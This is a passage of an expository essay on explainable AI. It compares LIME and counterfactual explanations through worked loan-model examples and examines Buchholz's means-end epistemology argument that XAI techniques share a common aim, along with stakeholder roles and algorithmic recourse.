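# Do explainable AI techniques share a common aim?

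## What do LIME and counterfactual explanations do, and how do they differ?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops techniques to make opaque machine learning models, or their outputs, intelligible to people. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term to the expert systems of half a century ago and attribute its current popularity to machine learning. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, while a counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed the model's output. Whether such different techniques share an aim is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science, and it is hard to judge without knowing what each technique computes.

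### Opaque models

A machine learning (ML) method, such as deep learning, is a general procedure that includes learning from data. An ML model is the particular function that the learning has produced. For example, a bank might apply a method to records of past borrowers' incomes, ages, addresses and repayments to produce a model that estimates risk from a new applicant's details.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses this loan case and explains where the difficulty comes from. Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final values of the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings), so they do not fully determine how the model solves its problem. This is a large part of machine learning's appeal, since learning can find subtle solutions that a programmer would probably miss. It also means that the developers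 may not know why the model rated a given applicant a bad risk. Looking up the parameter values seldom explains the rating, because the parameters interact in ways that are almost impossible to follow by eye.

A model is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot grasp how it works. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to someone at a certain time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik understands these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. A table of connection weights might satisfy an engineer but not help the loan applicant understand the output.

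An opaque model is often called a black box. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes it as a model whose inputs and outputs people can scrutinise, but whose reasoning largely resists human understanding. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, retell a case that shows the danger. A model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients, presumably because hospitals had treated them fastest. A hospital that relied on the model would have made patients with asthma wait for treatment.

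XAI has two broad approaches. One is to choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, and the other is to keep an opaque model and apply a technique to it after training. LIME and counterfactual explanations are both techniques of the second kind, which are called post hoc.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for models too complicated to describe as a whole. They reasoned that a handful of weights may describe how such a model behaves near one input, even if no handful could describe it everywhere. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it only requires feeding the model inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its internals. It is still widely used, and people are still modifying it, as in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026).

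LIME explains a model's output for one input, x. It makes a few thousand altered copies of x by removing words at random from a text, greying out patches of an image, or changing the values in a row of numbers. It runs each copy through the model, records the output, and gives more weight to copies closer to x. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. The simple model's coefficients, one per feature, are the explanation, which makes LIME a feature attribution method.

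In symbols, the explanation of x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the opaque model, which returns a number (in classification, the probability of one class). G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is any one of them. The proximity measure π_x determines how much each copy counts. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracketed expression smallest, and ξ(x) is that g.

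Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the general formula as follows:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. z′ is the same copy in a form that a person can read, such as a list of the words present, even if the model itself uses a less readable form. D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ from x is weighted 37 per cent as much as a copy that coincides with x, and one at distance 2σ less than 2 per cent as much. LIME uses Ω to exclude explanations with more than K features. It picks K features with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

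In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. For one post, LIME put large weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have no connection with either subject. The accuracy figure had not revealed this problem. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

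LIME's formula leaves many details open, and the public software fills them in. Garreau and von Luxburg analyse the default version for tables of numbers. It cuts each feature into four bins, with a quarter of the data in each. To make a copy of x, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from inside it, so the copies are spread over the whole range of the data rather than clustered around x. A copy's closeness to x depends on how many features fall in the same bin for both. With the default width, a copy that shares no bin with x still counts for just over half as much as one that shares them all (exp(−2/3), or 0.51, which follows from their formula), so the explanation is only loosely local. Each weight in the explanation applies to a range, such as "income between 28 and 36", rather than giving an effect per pound.

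### How the counterfactual search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had a different reader in mind, the person a computer has made a decision about. They thought it extremely hard to convey a modern model's internal state to a layperson, and doubted that she needed to know it. In their standard example, a bank refuses someone a loan because her income is £30,000, but would have offered her one if it had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that certain variables had, and other values that would have led the model to return a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

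Finding the small change is an optimisation problem:

argmin over x′ max over λ of [ λ · (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The original input is x, and x′ is the altered input that the search is trying to find. The model is f_w, with parameters w, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The number λ sets how much weight the squared term gets. In practice, the program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

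Wachter and colleagues note that the search for a counterfactual uses the same optimiser as training, but adjusts the input while the model's weights w stay fixed, instead of adjusting w while the data stay fixed. They run the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck in a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

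Most of the difficulty is in d. A year's difference in age and a pound's difference in income are not comparable, so somebody has to decide on an exchange rate. As a first choice the three propose

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where the sum runs over the features k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k: take how far each person in the data is from the median, and then take the median of those distances. A feature that varies widely from person to person is thus cheap to change. Adding up absolute differences, as opposed to squared ones, also tends to give solutions that change few features and leave the rest alone, and a short list of changes is easier to take in.

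They show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under plain squared distance, the nearest input with an average predicted grade had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When the distance allowed for the spread of each feature, it had 3.0 and 34.0. For another student, plain squared distance gave a grade average of minus 1.6.

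In Wachter and colleagues' experiment, the search for counterfactuals changed the race of the black students in the examples to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. However, they warn that a feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have affected the prediction.

Later work has mostly kept this scheme and changed the penalties. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, restate it as a loss for missing the target plus a penalty for moving away from x. They also list what researchers have since required of a good counterfactual besides nearness, for instance that the person could make the change and that the altered input is plausible. Nearness alone is a weak condition because, for images, attackers use essentially the same search to fool a classifier with changes that people can barely see.

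### One applicant, two loan models

An example with an invented applicant and two invented models shows how the two techniques differ. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 10, both in thousands of pounds.

Model A computes log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal. Zero means even odds, and the bank approves at zero or above.

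log-odds = 0.2 × (income − 45) − 0.5 × (debt − 10)

For this applicant the result is 0.2 × (−15) − 0.5 × 0 = −3. Her probability of approval is just under 5 per cent, so the bank refuses her application.

Fitting a LIME-style linear model, without the bins, to the log-odds around her gives a weight of 0.2 for income and −0.5 for debt. The width of the neighbourhood makes no difference, because Model A's log-odds are linear everywhere. Counterfactuals that change one feature at a time show that she would get the loan with an income of 45 or with debts of 4.

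For Model A, the two techniques give the same information in different units, because anyone who also knows the score of −3 can compute each output from the other. She is 3 short, and each extra thousand of income adds 0.2, so she needs 3 / 0.2 = 15 thousand more, for an income of 45 thousand. Each thousand less of debt adds 0.5, so she could instead pay off 3 / 0.5 = 6 thousand, leaving 4 thousand. Conversely, if 15 thousand more income closes a gap of 3, the weight on income must be 3 / 15 = 0.2, and the weight on debt can be computed the same way.

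Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose each change is divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is 10 for income and 3 for debt. The change in income then has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the change in debt has a distance of 6/3 = 2, so the search returns the income of 45. If debts vary more among applicants, with a deviation of 6, the change in debt has a distance of only 1 and the search returns debts of 4. Plain squared distance would change both features and return an income of about 32.1 with debts of about 4.8.

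LIME's weights also depend on whether it fits the probability, as Ribeiro and colleagues do, or the log-odds, as in the example. A narrow fit to Model A's probability gives weights of roughly 0.009 and −0.023. The ratio between them is unchanged, but extending that line to a probability of one half would suggest that she needs an income of about 80, because the curve is nearly flat where she is now and gets steeper further on. The counterfactual stays at 45 on either scale, since the log-odds are zero exactly where the probability is one half.

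The software's default bins change the result again. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each weight is proportional to the model's own coefficient and that features the model ignores get a weight of zero. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they had found much the same for a simplified version of LIME, but also that the size of the weights depends on the chosen width in a complicated way. So Model A is about as favourable a case as one could design, and converting between the two outputs still requires the right scale and no bins.

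Model B is cruder. It ignores debt and returns 1 (approve) if income is at least 45 and 0 (refuse) otherwise, so it also refuses the same applicant. If we draw samples with incomes between 25 and 35 and fit a line, every sample gets a 0, so the best line is flat and the weight on income is zero. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a version of LIME without bins and with independent Gaussian samples, each weight depends only on the covariance between the feature and the model's output. When the output is the same for every sample, that covariance is zero, and so is the weight.

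The counterfactual is still an income of 45.

The flat line matches Model B perfectly within the neighbourhood, so the loss L is exactly zero. It correctly shows that small differences in income don't change the model's output for people who earn between 25 and 35. But it leaves out the fact about Model B that the applicant would most like to know.

The obvious remedy is to widen the neighbourhood. The table gives the least-squares line for several ranges of income. All samples in a range count equally, and debt varies independently and has zero weight in every range.

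| Incomes sampled | Weight on income | Fitted output for the applicant | Income at which the line reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 35 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 10 to 50 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 52.9 |
| 0 to 60 | 0.019 | 0.25 | 43.3 |

The model is the same in every row. Widening the range brings income into the explanation, but it moves the fitted value away from the true output for the applicant, which is 0. The line also puts the threshold too high in one case and too low in the other.

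The default bins give yet another result. Suppose they divide incomes at 28, 36 and 45. The applicant is in the bin from 28 to 36, where the output is always 0. The output averages one third over the other three bins, so the formula of Garreau and von Luxburg gives her bin a weight of −1/3. She would correctly learn that an income between 28 and 36 counts against her, but not that she needs to reach 45.

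Wachter and colleagues fit lines to a curve of one variable, using ranges of different width around the same point. Some lines slope up and others down. Someone who wanted a score of −10 and trusted the narrowest fit would pick an input whose true score is 91.5. They compare this to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but a long one may call for a motorway that starts off in another direction. With two-dimensional data, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports that LIME's fitted boundary sometimes followed the overall shape of the model's boundary but missed the direction of the part nearest the input.

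Another option is to move the neighbourhood instead of stretching it. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) compares LIME with GSLS, a technique that builds its neighbourhood around the nearest point on the decision boundary. For Model B that means sampling around 45. With incomes from 40 to 50, the weight on income jumps to 0.15 and the line reaches one half at exactly 45. But placing the samples there requires first finding the nearest point at which the decision flips, which is what a counterfactual search looks for.

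Model B is awkward for the counterfactual search too, but for a different reason. The optimiser that Wachter and colleagues use follows the slope of the model's output, and Model B's output is flat on either side of 45. Altmeyer and colleagues describe alternatives for such models, including Growing Spheres, which searches further and further from the original input until the output changes. They stress that a counterfactual is guaranteed to get the other output, because the search queries the model itself. A fitted line can agree with the model 99 times in 100 and still be wrong about the case being explained. However, the guarantee covers only the altered input, not the values between 30 and 45.

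A counterfactual can be the same for two models that behave differently. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant "with an income of 45 you would have got the loan" under either Model A or Model B. Under Model A, every extra thousand improves her odds, and paying off debt would work too. Under Model B, raising her income to 44 would not help, and neither would paying off debt. The local fit distinguishes the models, with weights of 0.2 and −0.5 for Model A and two zeros for Model B. The income counterfactual therefore misses a difference that the fit shows, but for Model B the fit misses that an income of 45 would be enough.

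Liao and Varshney sort XAI techniques by the questions users might ask. Feature weights like LIME's answer "Why?", and a counterfactual answers "How to be that?", meaning how to get a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues go further and call the two approaches "generally incomparable", since a counterfactual is no use to someone who wants a local linear approximation, and the approximation is little use to someone wondering whether to reapply after a pay rise. Yet both techniques start from the same refusal by the same opaque model, and both are supposed to make it intelligible to somebody, which leaves open whether they are two attempts at one task or two different tasks.

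## What is the argument that they share one aim?

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that LIME, counterfactual explanations and other XAI techniques are attempts at the same general task. Researchers disagree about what that task is. Some want to make models interpretable, and others want to make them understandable or transparent. Others think that all these words are vague and hide the real goals, such as safety or non-discrimination. The tools vary just as much, from simple local approximations to pictures, sentences, counterfactuals and lists of feature weights. Buchholz thinks that "XAI" is still more than a label for several unconnected projects. He bases his argument on means-end epistemology, the view that one ought to adopt those means that further one's epistemic ends. Epistemic ends concern what somebody believes, knows or understands.

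### The steps of the argument

He does not number his steps, but one can set them out like this:

1. People who work on XAI develop instruments, such as LIME and the counterfactual search.
2. They intend these instruments to produce explanations of the ML methods to which they apply them.
3. Therefore, at the most general level, XAI seeks to provide instruments that produce explanations of ML methods.
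4. Anyone who sets out to produce an explanation wants to affect what some person believes, knows or understands.
5. Therefore people who develop or use XAI pursue epistemic ends, and the instruments are their means.
6. Means-end epistemology is about which means a person ought to adopt for a given epistemic end.
7. Therefore one can frame problems of XAI as problems of means-end epistemology.

Line 3 is the general aim. It covers LIME and counterfactual explanations because it leaves out everything on which they differ, namely their instruments and what they produce. LIME fits a line to a few thousand altered inputs and produces the list of weights, while the counterfactual method searches for the nearest input with a different output and produces the sentence about an income of £45,000. The aim also covers a program that writes a sentence on why a photograph shows a Western Grebe (a water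 bird), and one that describes which parts of the traffic scene a self-driving car's software relied on. Buchholz restricts the claim to techniques that people apply to opaque methods, so it does not directly cover work on models that are readable from the start.

LIME and the counterfactual search both work on a finished model, not on the method that produced it, and neither explains deep learning. They fit the wording of the general aim only if explaining a model's output counts as explaining some aspect of the method behind it. Buchholz allows this, since on his account the thing explained can be a particular aspect of an ML method.

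### Two stipulations

Two terms in line 3 have special meanings. One is "explanations", which Buchholz calls "dangerously loaded" because philosophers disagree about what a proper explanation is. He avoids the dispute by using the word for "the different kinds of outputs that are produced by XAI techniques", whether or not they meet some definition of a proper explanation. In this sense, the weight of −1/3 that LIME's default bins gave the applicant's income under Model B is an explanation, even though she could not have learned from it that she needed to reach 45.

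The other term is "XAI" itself, when it is the subject of a verb like "seeks". A field of research cannot want anything, and he explains in a note that phrases like "the aim of XAI" are shorthand that equates the field with "the people working on or applying XAI". So the claim that LIME and counterfactual explanations share an aim is a claim about the people who build or use them. In this sense, "XAI" includes a bank's complaints department that sends out counterfactuals and a doctor who consults a list of weights.

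This stipulation also affects line 5. In the preprint, Buchholz wrote that XAI "pursues an epistemic end", as if the field had one end of its own. He later made the more careful claim that people usually pursue epistemic ends, in the plural, when they develop or use XAI. The general aim stayed the same, but the new wording no longer suggests that everyone in the field wants people to learn the same thing.

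### Means-end epistemology

Buchholz takes epistemology to be about what people ought to believe, as ethics is about what they ought to do. Means-end epistemologists hold that what a person ought to believe depends on what they are trying to achieve. Their central principle is that, given an epistemic end, a person ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end.

Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, describe this as treating epistemic rationality as a form of instrumental rationality, which consists in taking the means to one's ends. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called normative epistemology a branch of engineering and "the technology of truth-seeking". Huber later argues in his book *Belief and Counterfactuals* that all imperatives are hypothetical. A hypothetical imperative has the form "if you want this, do that",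 whereas a categorical one applies to people whatever they want.

Buchholz illustrates the principle with Anne, who wants to hold only true beliefs. She believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low. In fact, her application listed her salary with two digits swapped. Once she receives this information, she ought to adopt means that lead her to replace the false belief with the true one, because that furthers her end.

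Anne could use XAI techniques, among other means. Suppose she earns £51,000 but the form listed £15,000. A counterfactual explanation that gave £45,000 as a sufficient income would show her that something was wrong, because she already earns more than that. An explanation that gave only a negative weight for income would describe the model accurately, but it might only reinforce her mistake.

### Two ways to find the truth

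The principle is of interest because different epistemic ends can call for different means, which Buchholz shows by drawing on the work of Oliver Schulte. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) studies rules for drawing general conclusions from observations that arrive one at a time. The basic end is to converge to the truth, which means eventually settling on the correct hypothesis and keeping it, possibly without ever being certain. A rule is reliable if it does this for every sequence of observations consistent with what the inquirer already knows. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) calls the tradition of judging methods this way convergentism and traces it to the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

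Critics had long objected that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour, however silly, in the short run. Schulte replies by adding further goals, including speed and stability. A reliable rule is as fast as possible if every other reliable rule that is sometimes faster is also sometimes slower. A rule retracts when it drops a hypothesis it had put forward, and the most stable reliable rules have the fewest retractions in the worst case.

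His example of a conflict between speed and stability is a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An inquirer examines emeralds one by one and knows that one of two hypotheses is true. Either all the emeralds are green, or they are all "grue", which means that those examined before a certain time are green and those examined from then on are blue. Suppose that time falls just before the inquirer examines the tenth emerald. The first nine will be green in either case, so the inquirer can't tell which hypothesis is true until examining the tenth.

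| Rule | Settles on the truth if all are green | Settles on the truth if all are grue | Retractions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture "green" at once | at the start | at the tenth emerald | 1 |
| Conjecture "grue" at once | at the tenth emerald | at the start | 1 |
| Wait for the tenth emerald | at the tenth emerald | at the tenth emerald | 0 |

All three rules are reliable. Waiting is never faster than conjecturing "green" at once and is sometimes slower, so an inquirer who wants speed should not wait. But an early conjecture may have to be retracted, so an inquirer who wants to avoid retractions has to wait. No rule achieves both goals, so the two inquirers should proceed differently even though both aim to find the truth about the emeralds.

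Buchholz needs this combination of a shared general end and different methods. He cites the result as a conflict between two ends, each with its own ideal method. That is correct for this problem, but Schulte also shows that the conflict does not arise in every problem. Suppose the change from green to blue could come at any emerald, or never. Waiting for the evidence to decide is no longer reliable, because if all the emeralds are green, no number of them will prove it. The inquirer has to commit to "all green" at some point while a blue emerald could still turn up, so one retraction is always possible. The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears. This rule requires at most one retraction and is also as fast as possible. Schulte proves that it is the only reliable rule with both properties.

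The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) similarly describes a trade-off between stable and quick belief when two equally simple hypotheses both fit the data. The inquirer then has to withhold judgement to be sure of avoiding an unnecessary change of mind.

### Why the principle speaks of sets

The second emerald problem helps explain why the principle mentions "certain means" rather than the one right means. Buchholz takes the phrase to refer to a set, so more than one instrument can serve the same end. The sets for two different ends may also overlap, so one instrument can serve both.

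When the colour can change at any time, many rules are as fast as possible. One of them first conjectures that the change will come at the third emerald, and switches to "all green" if it does not. This rule may have to retract twice. Many rules retract at most once, including one that waits for five emeralds before it conjectures anything, but waiting makes it slower. Only the natural rule is as fast as possible and also retracts at most once. If the critical time is fixed at the tenth emerald, no rule does both.

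The loan models are similar. Suppose one person wants to know how the output responds to small changes near the applicant, and another wants to know what income would have been enough. Under Model A, either technique can tell both people what they want to know. Under Model B, the local fit helps only the first person and the counterfactual only the second. So LIME and counterfactual explanations sometimes give the same information and sometimes do not, but this is not evidence against a shared general aim. It is not evidence for one either, because two unrelated tools can also happen to be useful for the same job.

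The parallel with induction is limited because Schulte defines speed and stability mathematically and can prove which rules achieve them, while Buchholz has no comparable definition of a successful explanation. He can argue that a technique suits an end but cannot prove it. Some ends are also more specific than others, and fewer means achieve them. For example, fewer rules converge to the truth with the fewest retractions than converge to the truth at all. In XAI, an end becomes more specific when one states what one wants to explain and to whom.

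### Both directions of "if and only if"

Buchholz insists that the principle is a biconditional, meaning that one ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers the end.

The applicant wants to know what income would have been enough under Model B. Without the "if" claim, the bank could admit that a counterfactual would tell her and still deny that it ought to provide one. Without the "only if" claim, a regulator could require the bank to send her LIME's local weights, even though both are zero and don't give her that information. Buchholz wants to exclude both kinds of case, so that the end determines which instruments are suitable.

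The "only if" claim also conflicts with rules that some epistemologists have proposed for all inquirers, whatever their ends. One such rule is to keep a generalisation until the evidence contradicts it. This works for "all ravens are black", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because a single white raven refutes it. But the rule can fail when the question is whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Someone who starts with "white" and then sees only black swans can count each one as an exception, so she can follow the rule forever without reaching the truth. A means-end epistemologist concludes that she should drop the rule for this question.

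Taken literally, the "if" claim is awkward, because it implies that one ought to adopt every helpful instrument. Buchholz accepts that several instruments will usually suit the same end, so a bank would have to send each applicant all of them. His phrase "admissible means" suggests a milder reading, on which one should choose only from the set of helpful instruments. He still follows the strict wording in one respect, maintaining that in principle one ought to adopt a helpful instrument even when privacy or proprietary software makes that impossible.

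### The premise that carries the most weight

Most of the steps are hard to deny. Nobody doubts that XAI researchers develop instruments. Once "explanation" means whatever the instruments output, they also produce explanations almost by definition, which invites the charge that the general aim is empty. The conclusion in line 7 is also modest, because it is only that one *can* frame the problems this way. He adopts means-end epistemology because it is useful for analysing XAI, and says he does not regard the philosophical debates about it as settled.

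That leaves line 4, the claim that anyone who sets out to produce an explanation wants to affect what someone believes, knows or understands. Without this claim, the general aim would just be to produce outputs of various kinds, and epistemology would have no bearing on it. Buchholz treats the claim as clear and adds that it is well established in psychology. But the psychologists he cites study explanation and understanding in general, while "explanation" in the general aim means any output of an XAI technique. Findings about explanations in the ordinary sense don't automatically apply to all such outputs.

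A bank could use a program that runs LIME on every loan application and deletes from the model any feature whose LIME weights are always close to zero. If nobody looked at the weights, they would inform no one, even though they are explanations by stipulation. The bank might only want a smaller model.

The premise therefore has to rest on what people in the field want rather than on the meaning of the word, and the stipulation about "the aim of XAI" helps here. For LIME and counterfactual explanations, the evidence is good. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people judge whether to trust a prediction, and anyone who saw the large weight on "Posting" learned that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. Wachter and colleagues wrote for people who want to know why a computer decided against them. For XAI as a whole, the premise generalises about what many researchers and users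 intend, and Buchholz supports it with four techniques. The program that prunes the loan model shows that some uses may fall outside it.

He also leaves open whether the intended effect is belief, knowledge or understanding. This makes the premise easier to accept, because a list of weights can give someone a true belief about a model without much understanding of it. But it also means two developers can both satisfy the premise while one wants a user to understand how a model works and the other only wants an applicant to know a number.

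## How can one aim lead to different methods for different people?

The general aim is too broad to determine whether a bank should send a refused applicant LIME's weights or a counterfactual, since both count as explanations. Buchholz makes it more specific by asking what somebody wants to explain (the topic) and to whom (the stakeholder). The refined aim is to provide instruments that produce explanations of a topic for a stakeholder.

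The topic and the stakeholder together determine an epistemic end, and the XAI instrument is the means to it. By the principle from means-end epistemology, one ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that end. People who share the general aim can therefore have good reason to build different instruments, because they are explaining different aspects of a model or explaining them to different people.

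People also usually want an explanation for some further reason, such as deciding whether to rely on a model. Buchholz calls this reason the goal, and adding it gives the extended aim: to provide instruments that produce explanations of a topic for a stakeholder to achieve a goal. To choose an instrument, one works backwards. One starts from the goal, asks what somebody would have to learn to achieve it, and then looks for a technique that would teach them that. (Whether the goal then replaces explanation as the real aim is a separate question.)

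### Who needs an explanation

Buchholz bases his list of stakeholders on *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which defines six roles that people can have in relation to an ML system. One of its examples is a lender that uses ML to assess applicants. Creators own or build the system and want to understand it well enough to improve it. Operators are the customer-facing staff who enter the data and receive the output. Executors are the senior staff who decide what to do with that output. Decision-subjects are the applicants, who may want to know how to get a lower risk score. Data-subjects are the people whose records the lender used for training, mostly earlier applicants. Examiners, such as financial regulators, audit the system and may want to run invented cases through it to see what changes the result.

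One person can have several roles. A driver who follows a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. Some cases are hard to classify, and Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment. Stakeholders' interests can also conflict. A lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well will game it.

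Buchholz lists only five of the roles and leaves out examiners. This hides one use of counterfactuals. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactuals have shown promise for regulators who want to check a model's fairness and robustness.

### Four techniques in one table

Buchholz classifies four techniques by topic, stakeholder and instrument: LIME, counterfactual explanations, Hendricks and colleagues' (2016) program that writes sentences about birds, and Kim and colleagues' (2018) program that describes what a self-driving car is doing. The last column of the table adds the goals he mentions later.

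| Technique | Topic | Stakeholder | Instrument | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | predictions in one part of the data | operators, executors | local approximation of a complex model | trust in the model |
| Counterfactual explanations | input-output relation | decision-subjects | counterfactual statements | to inform people, to help them contest a decision, and to show them how to get a better one |
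| Hendricks and colleagues | input-output relation | operators, executors | sentences about visible features | trust in the model |
| Kim and colleagues | the system's internal state | operators, executors | sentences based on a map of the system's attention | anticipating what the car will do |

The two programs that write sentences show why the topic matters. Their outputs look alike. One might mention a bird's long white neck, and the other the lack of cars in the lane ahead. But the bird sentence lists visible features in the photograph that distinguish the species from similar ones, whereas the driving sentence is based on the parts of the scene that the system relied on. The readers have the same role in both cases, so Buchholz attributes the difference in instruments to the difference in topic. Counterfactuals and the bird sentences have the same topic but are for different stakeholders.

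Buchholz concludes that the table's four different instruments are no coincidence. The table supports this only in part. LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so the table could equally list its topic as the input-output relation. LIME and the bird sentences would then be different instruments with the same topic, stakeholder and goal. Tomsett and colleagues name both as aids for operators. Buchholz grants that his exact entries are debatable, and his principle allows several instruments for one end. So different ends can explain some of the variety in XAI, but researchers would probably have invented several techniques even if they had all shared one end.

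### Does the topic vary separately from the stakeholder?

Zednik had already proposed that different people need different explanations. He adapts a scheme that David Marr devised for cognitive science, in which researchers ask what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware this happens. He then matches these questions to Tomsett and colleagues' roles:

- A bank teller who operates the loan system asks what it does. She has to know, for example, in which format to enter a date of birth.
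- Executors, examiners and applicants mostly ask why, which for Zednik means asking what the system's inputs and outputs correspond to in the world. An executor needs to know that an output of 0.794 indicates a high risk, and an examiner whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk.
- Creators ask how and where, because they need to change the system. It would help them to know, for example, whether it has formed some internal category that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy".

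Buchholz objects that the needs of different stakeholders cannot fully explain why methods differ, because one stakeholder can ask for different explanations. A loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask why the bank refused her, and then ask how the system works internally. The topic of her question has changed even though her role has not.

This is a fair point against a scheme that gives each role its own question, but Zednik is not that strict. He notes that creators can also use answers to what-questions, for instance to find parts of the input that the system could ignore. Applicants, he adds, may ask where a company processes their data, because privacy law differs between countries. Still, he mostly derives the question from the role, while Buchholz lets the topic and the stakeholder vary independently. Zednik also deliberately sets aside differences between individuals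 in the same role, such as their background knowledge.

Other work on users supports separating what people know from what they need to find out. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor wants an overview of a patient risk-assessment system when she starts using it, and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for treating roles as fairly static and for conflating what people know about ML with what they need to find out. An auditor might want the same detail about single cases as an engineer, without having the engineer's training. This is also a problem for Buchholz, because "operator" covers both a bank teller and a radiologist, and what either can learn from a list of weights depends on more than the role.

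### Counterfactuals for contesting a decision and for changing it

Buchholz uses the extended aim to assess the two main techniques. He concludes that counterfactuals are suitable for identifying and contesting an unfavourable decision, but that people should not use them for algorithmic recourse, which means telling a person how to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed counterfactuals for both purposes.

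The argument against using them for recourse comes from Karimi and colleagues. A counterfactual search changes a few features and holds the others fixed, but a person who acts on the result may not be able to hold the others fixed. The invented applicant from the loan example, who has an income of 30 and debts of 10 (in thousands of pounds), shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that Model A also considers tenure, the number of years she has been in her job:

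log-odds = 0.2 × (income − 45) − 0.5 × (debt − 10) + 0.5 × (tenure − 4)

The bank still approves scores of zero or above. She has been in her job for four years, so the new term is zero and her score is still −3. Suppose the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 45. She finds a new job that pays 45 and applies again. Her tenure is now zero years, so the new term is −2 and the bank refuses her again.

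| What she does | Income | Debt | Tenure | Log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | 4 | −3 | refuse |
| Gets a rise from her present employer | 45 | 10 | 4 | 0 | approve |
| Takes a new job at 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | −2 | refuse |
| Takes a new job at 55 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| Pays off 6 of her debts | 30 | 4 | 4 | 0 | approve |

The bank truthfully told her that someone with an income of 45, the same debts and four years in the job would have got the loan. She needs this kind of information to contest the decision, because it lets her check whether the bank had her income right and argue about whether 45 is a reasonable requirement. Side effects matter only when she tries to become the person the counterfactual describes, not when she contests a decision the bank has already made.

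Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to produce the counterfactual's features, and so the better decision, if and only if the features the person changes have no effect on any others. They also mention actions like the one in the example, where a better-paid job changes income and length of employment in a single step, but leave them to later work.

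Side effects can also help. In an example from the same paper, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of \$225,000. She earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank, so her total is \$200,000. If only her salary changed, she would need to earn \$100,000, and this is the counterfactual. However, people in the example save 30 per cent of what they earn, so a rise of \$10,000 also adds \$3,000 to her balance. Her total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000, or \$225,000. The \$25,000 rise in the counterfactual is two and a half times what she needed.

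Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for actions instead of altered inputs:

argmin over A of cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's present features and h is the model's decision. A is a set of actions, and x_A is what the features would become after those actions, including side effects. Computing x_A requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The program uses x to work out what the equations leave unexplained about the person, then applies the actions and recalculates every feature that depends on them.

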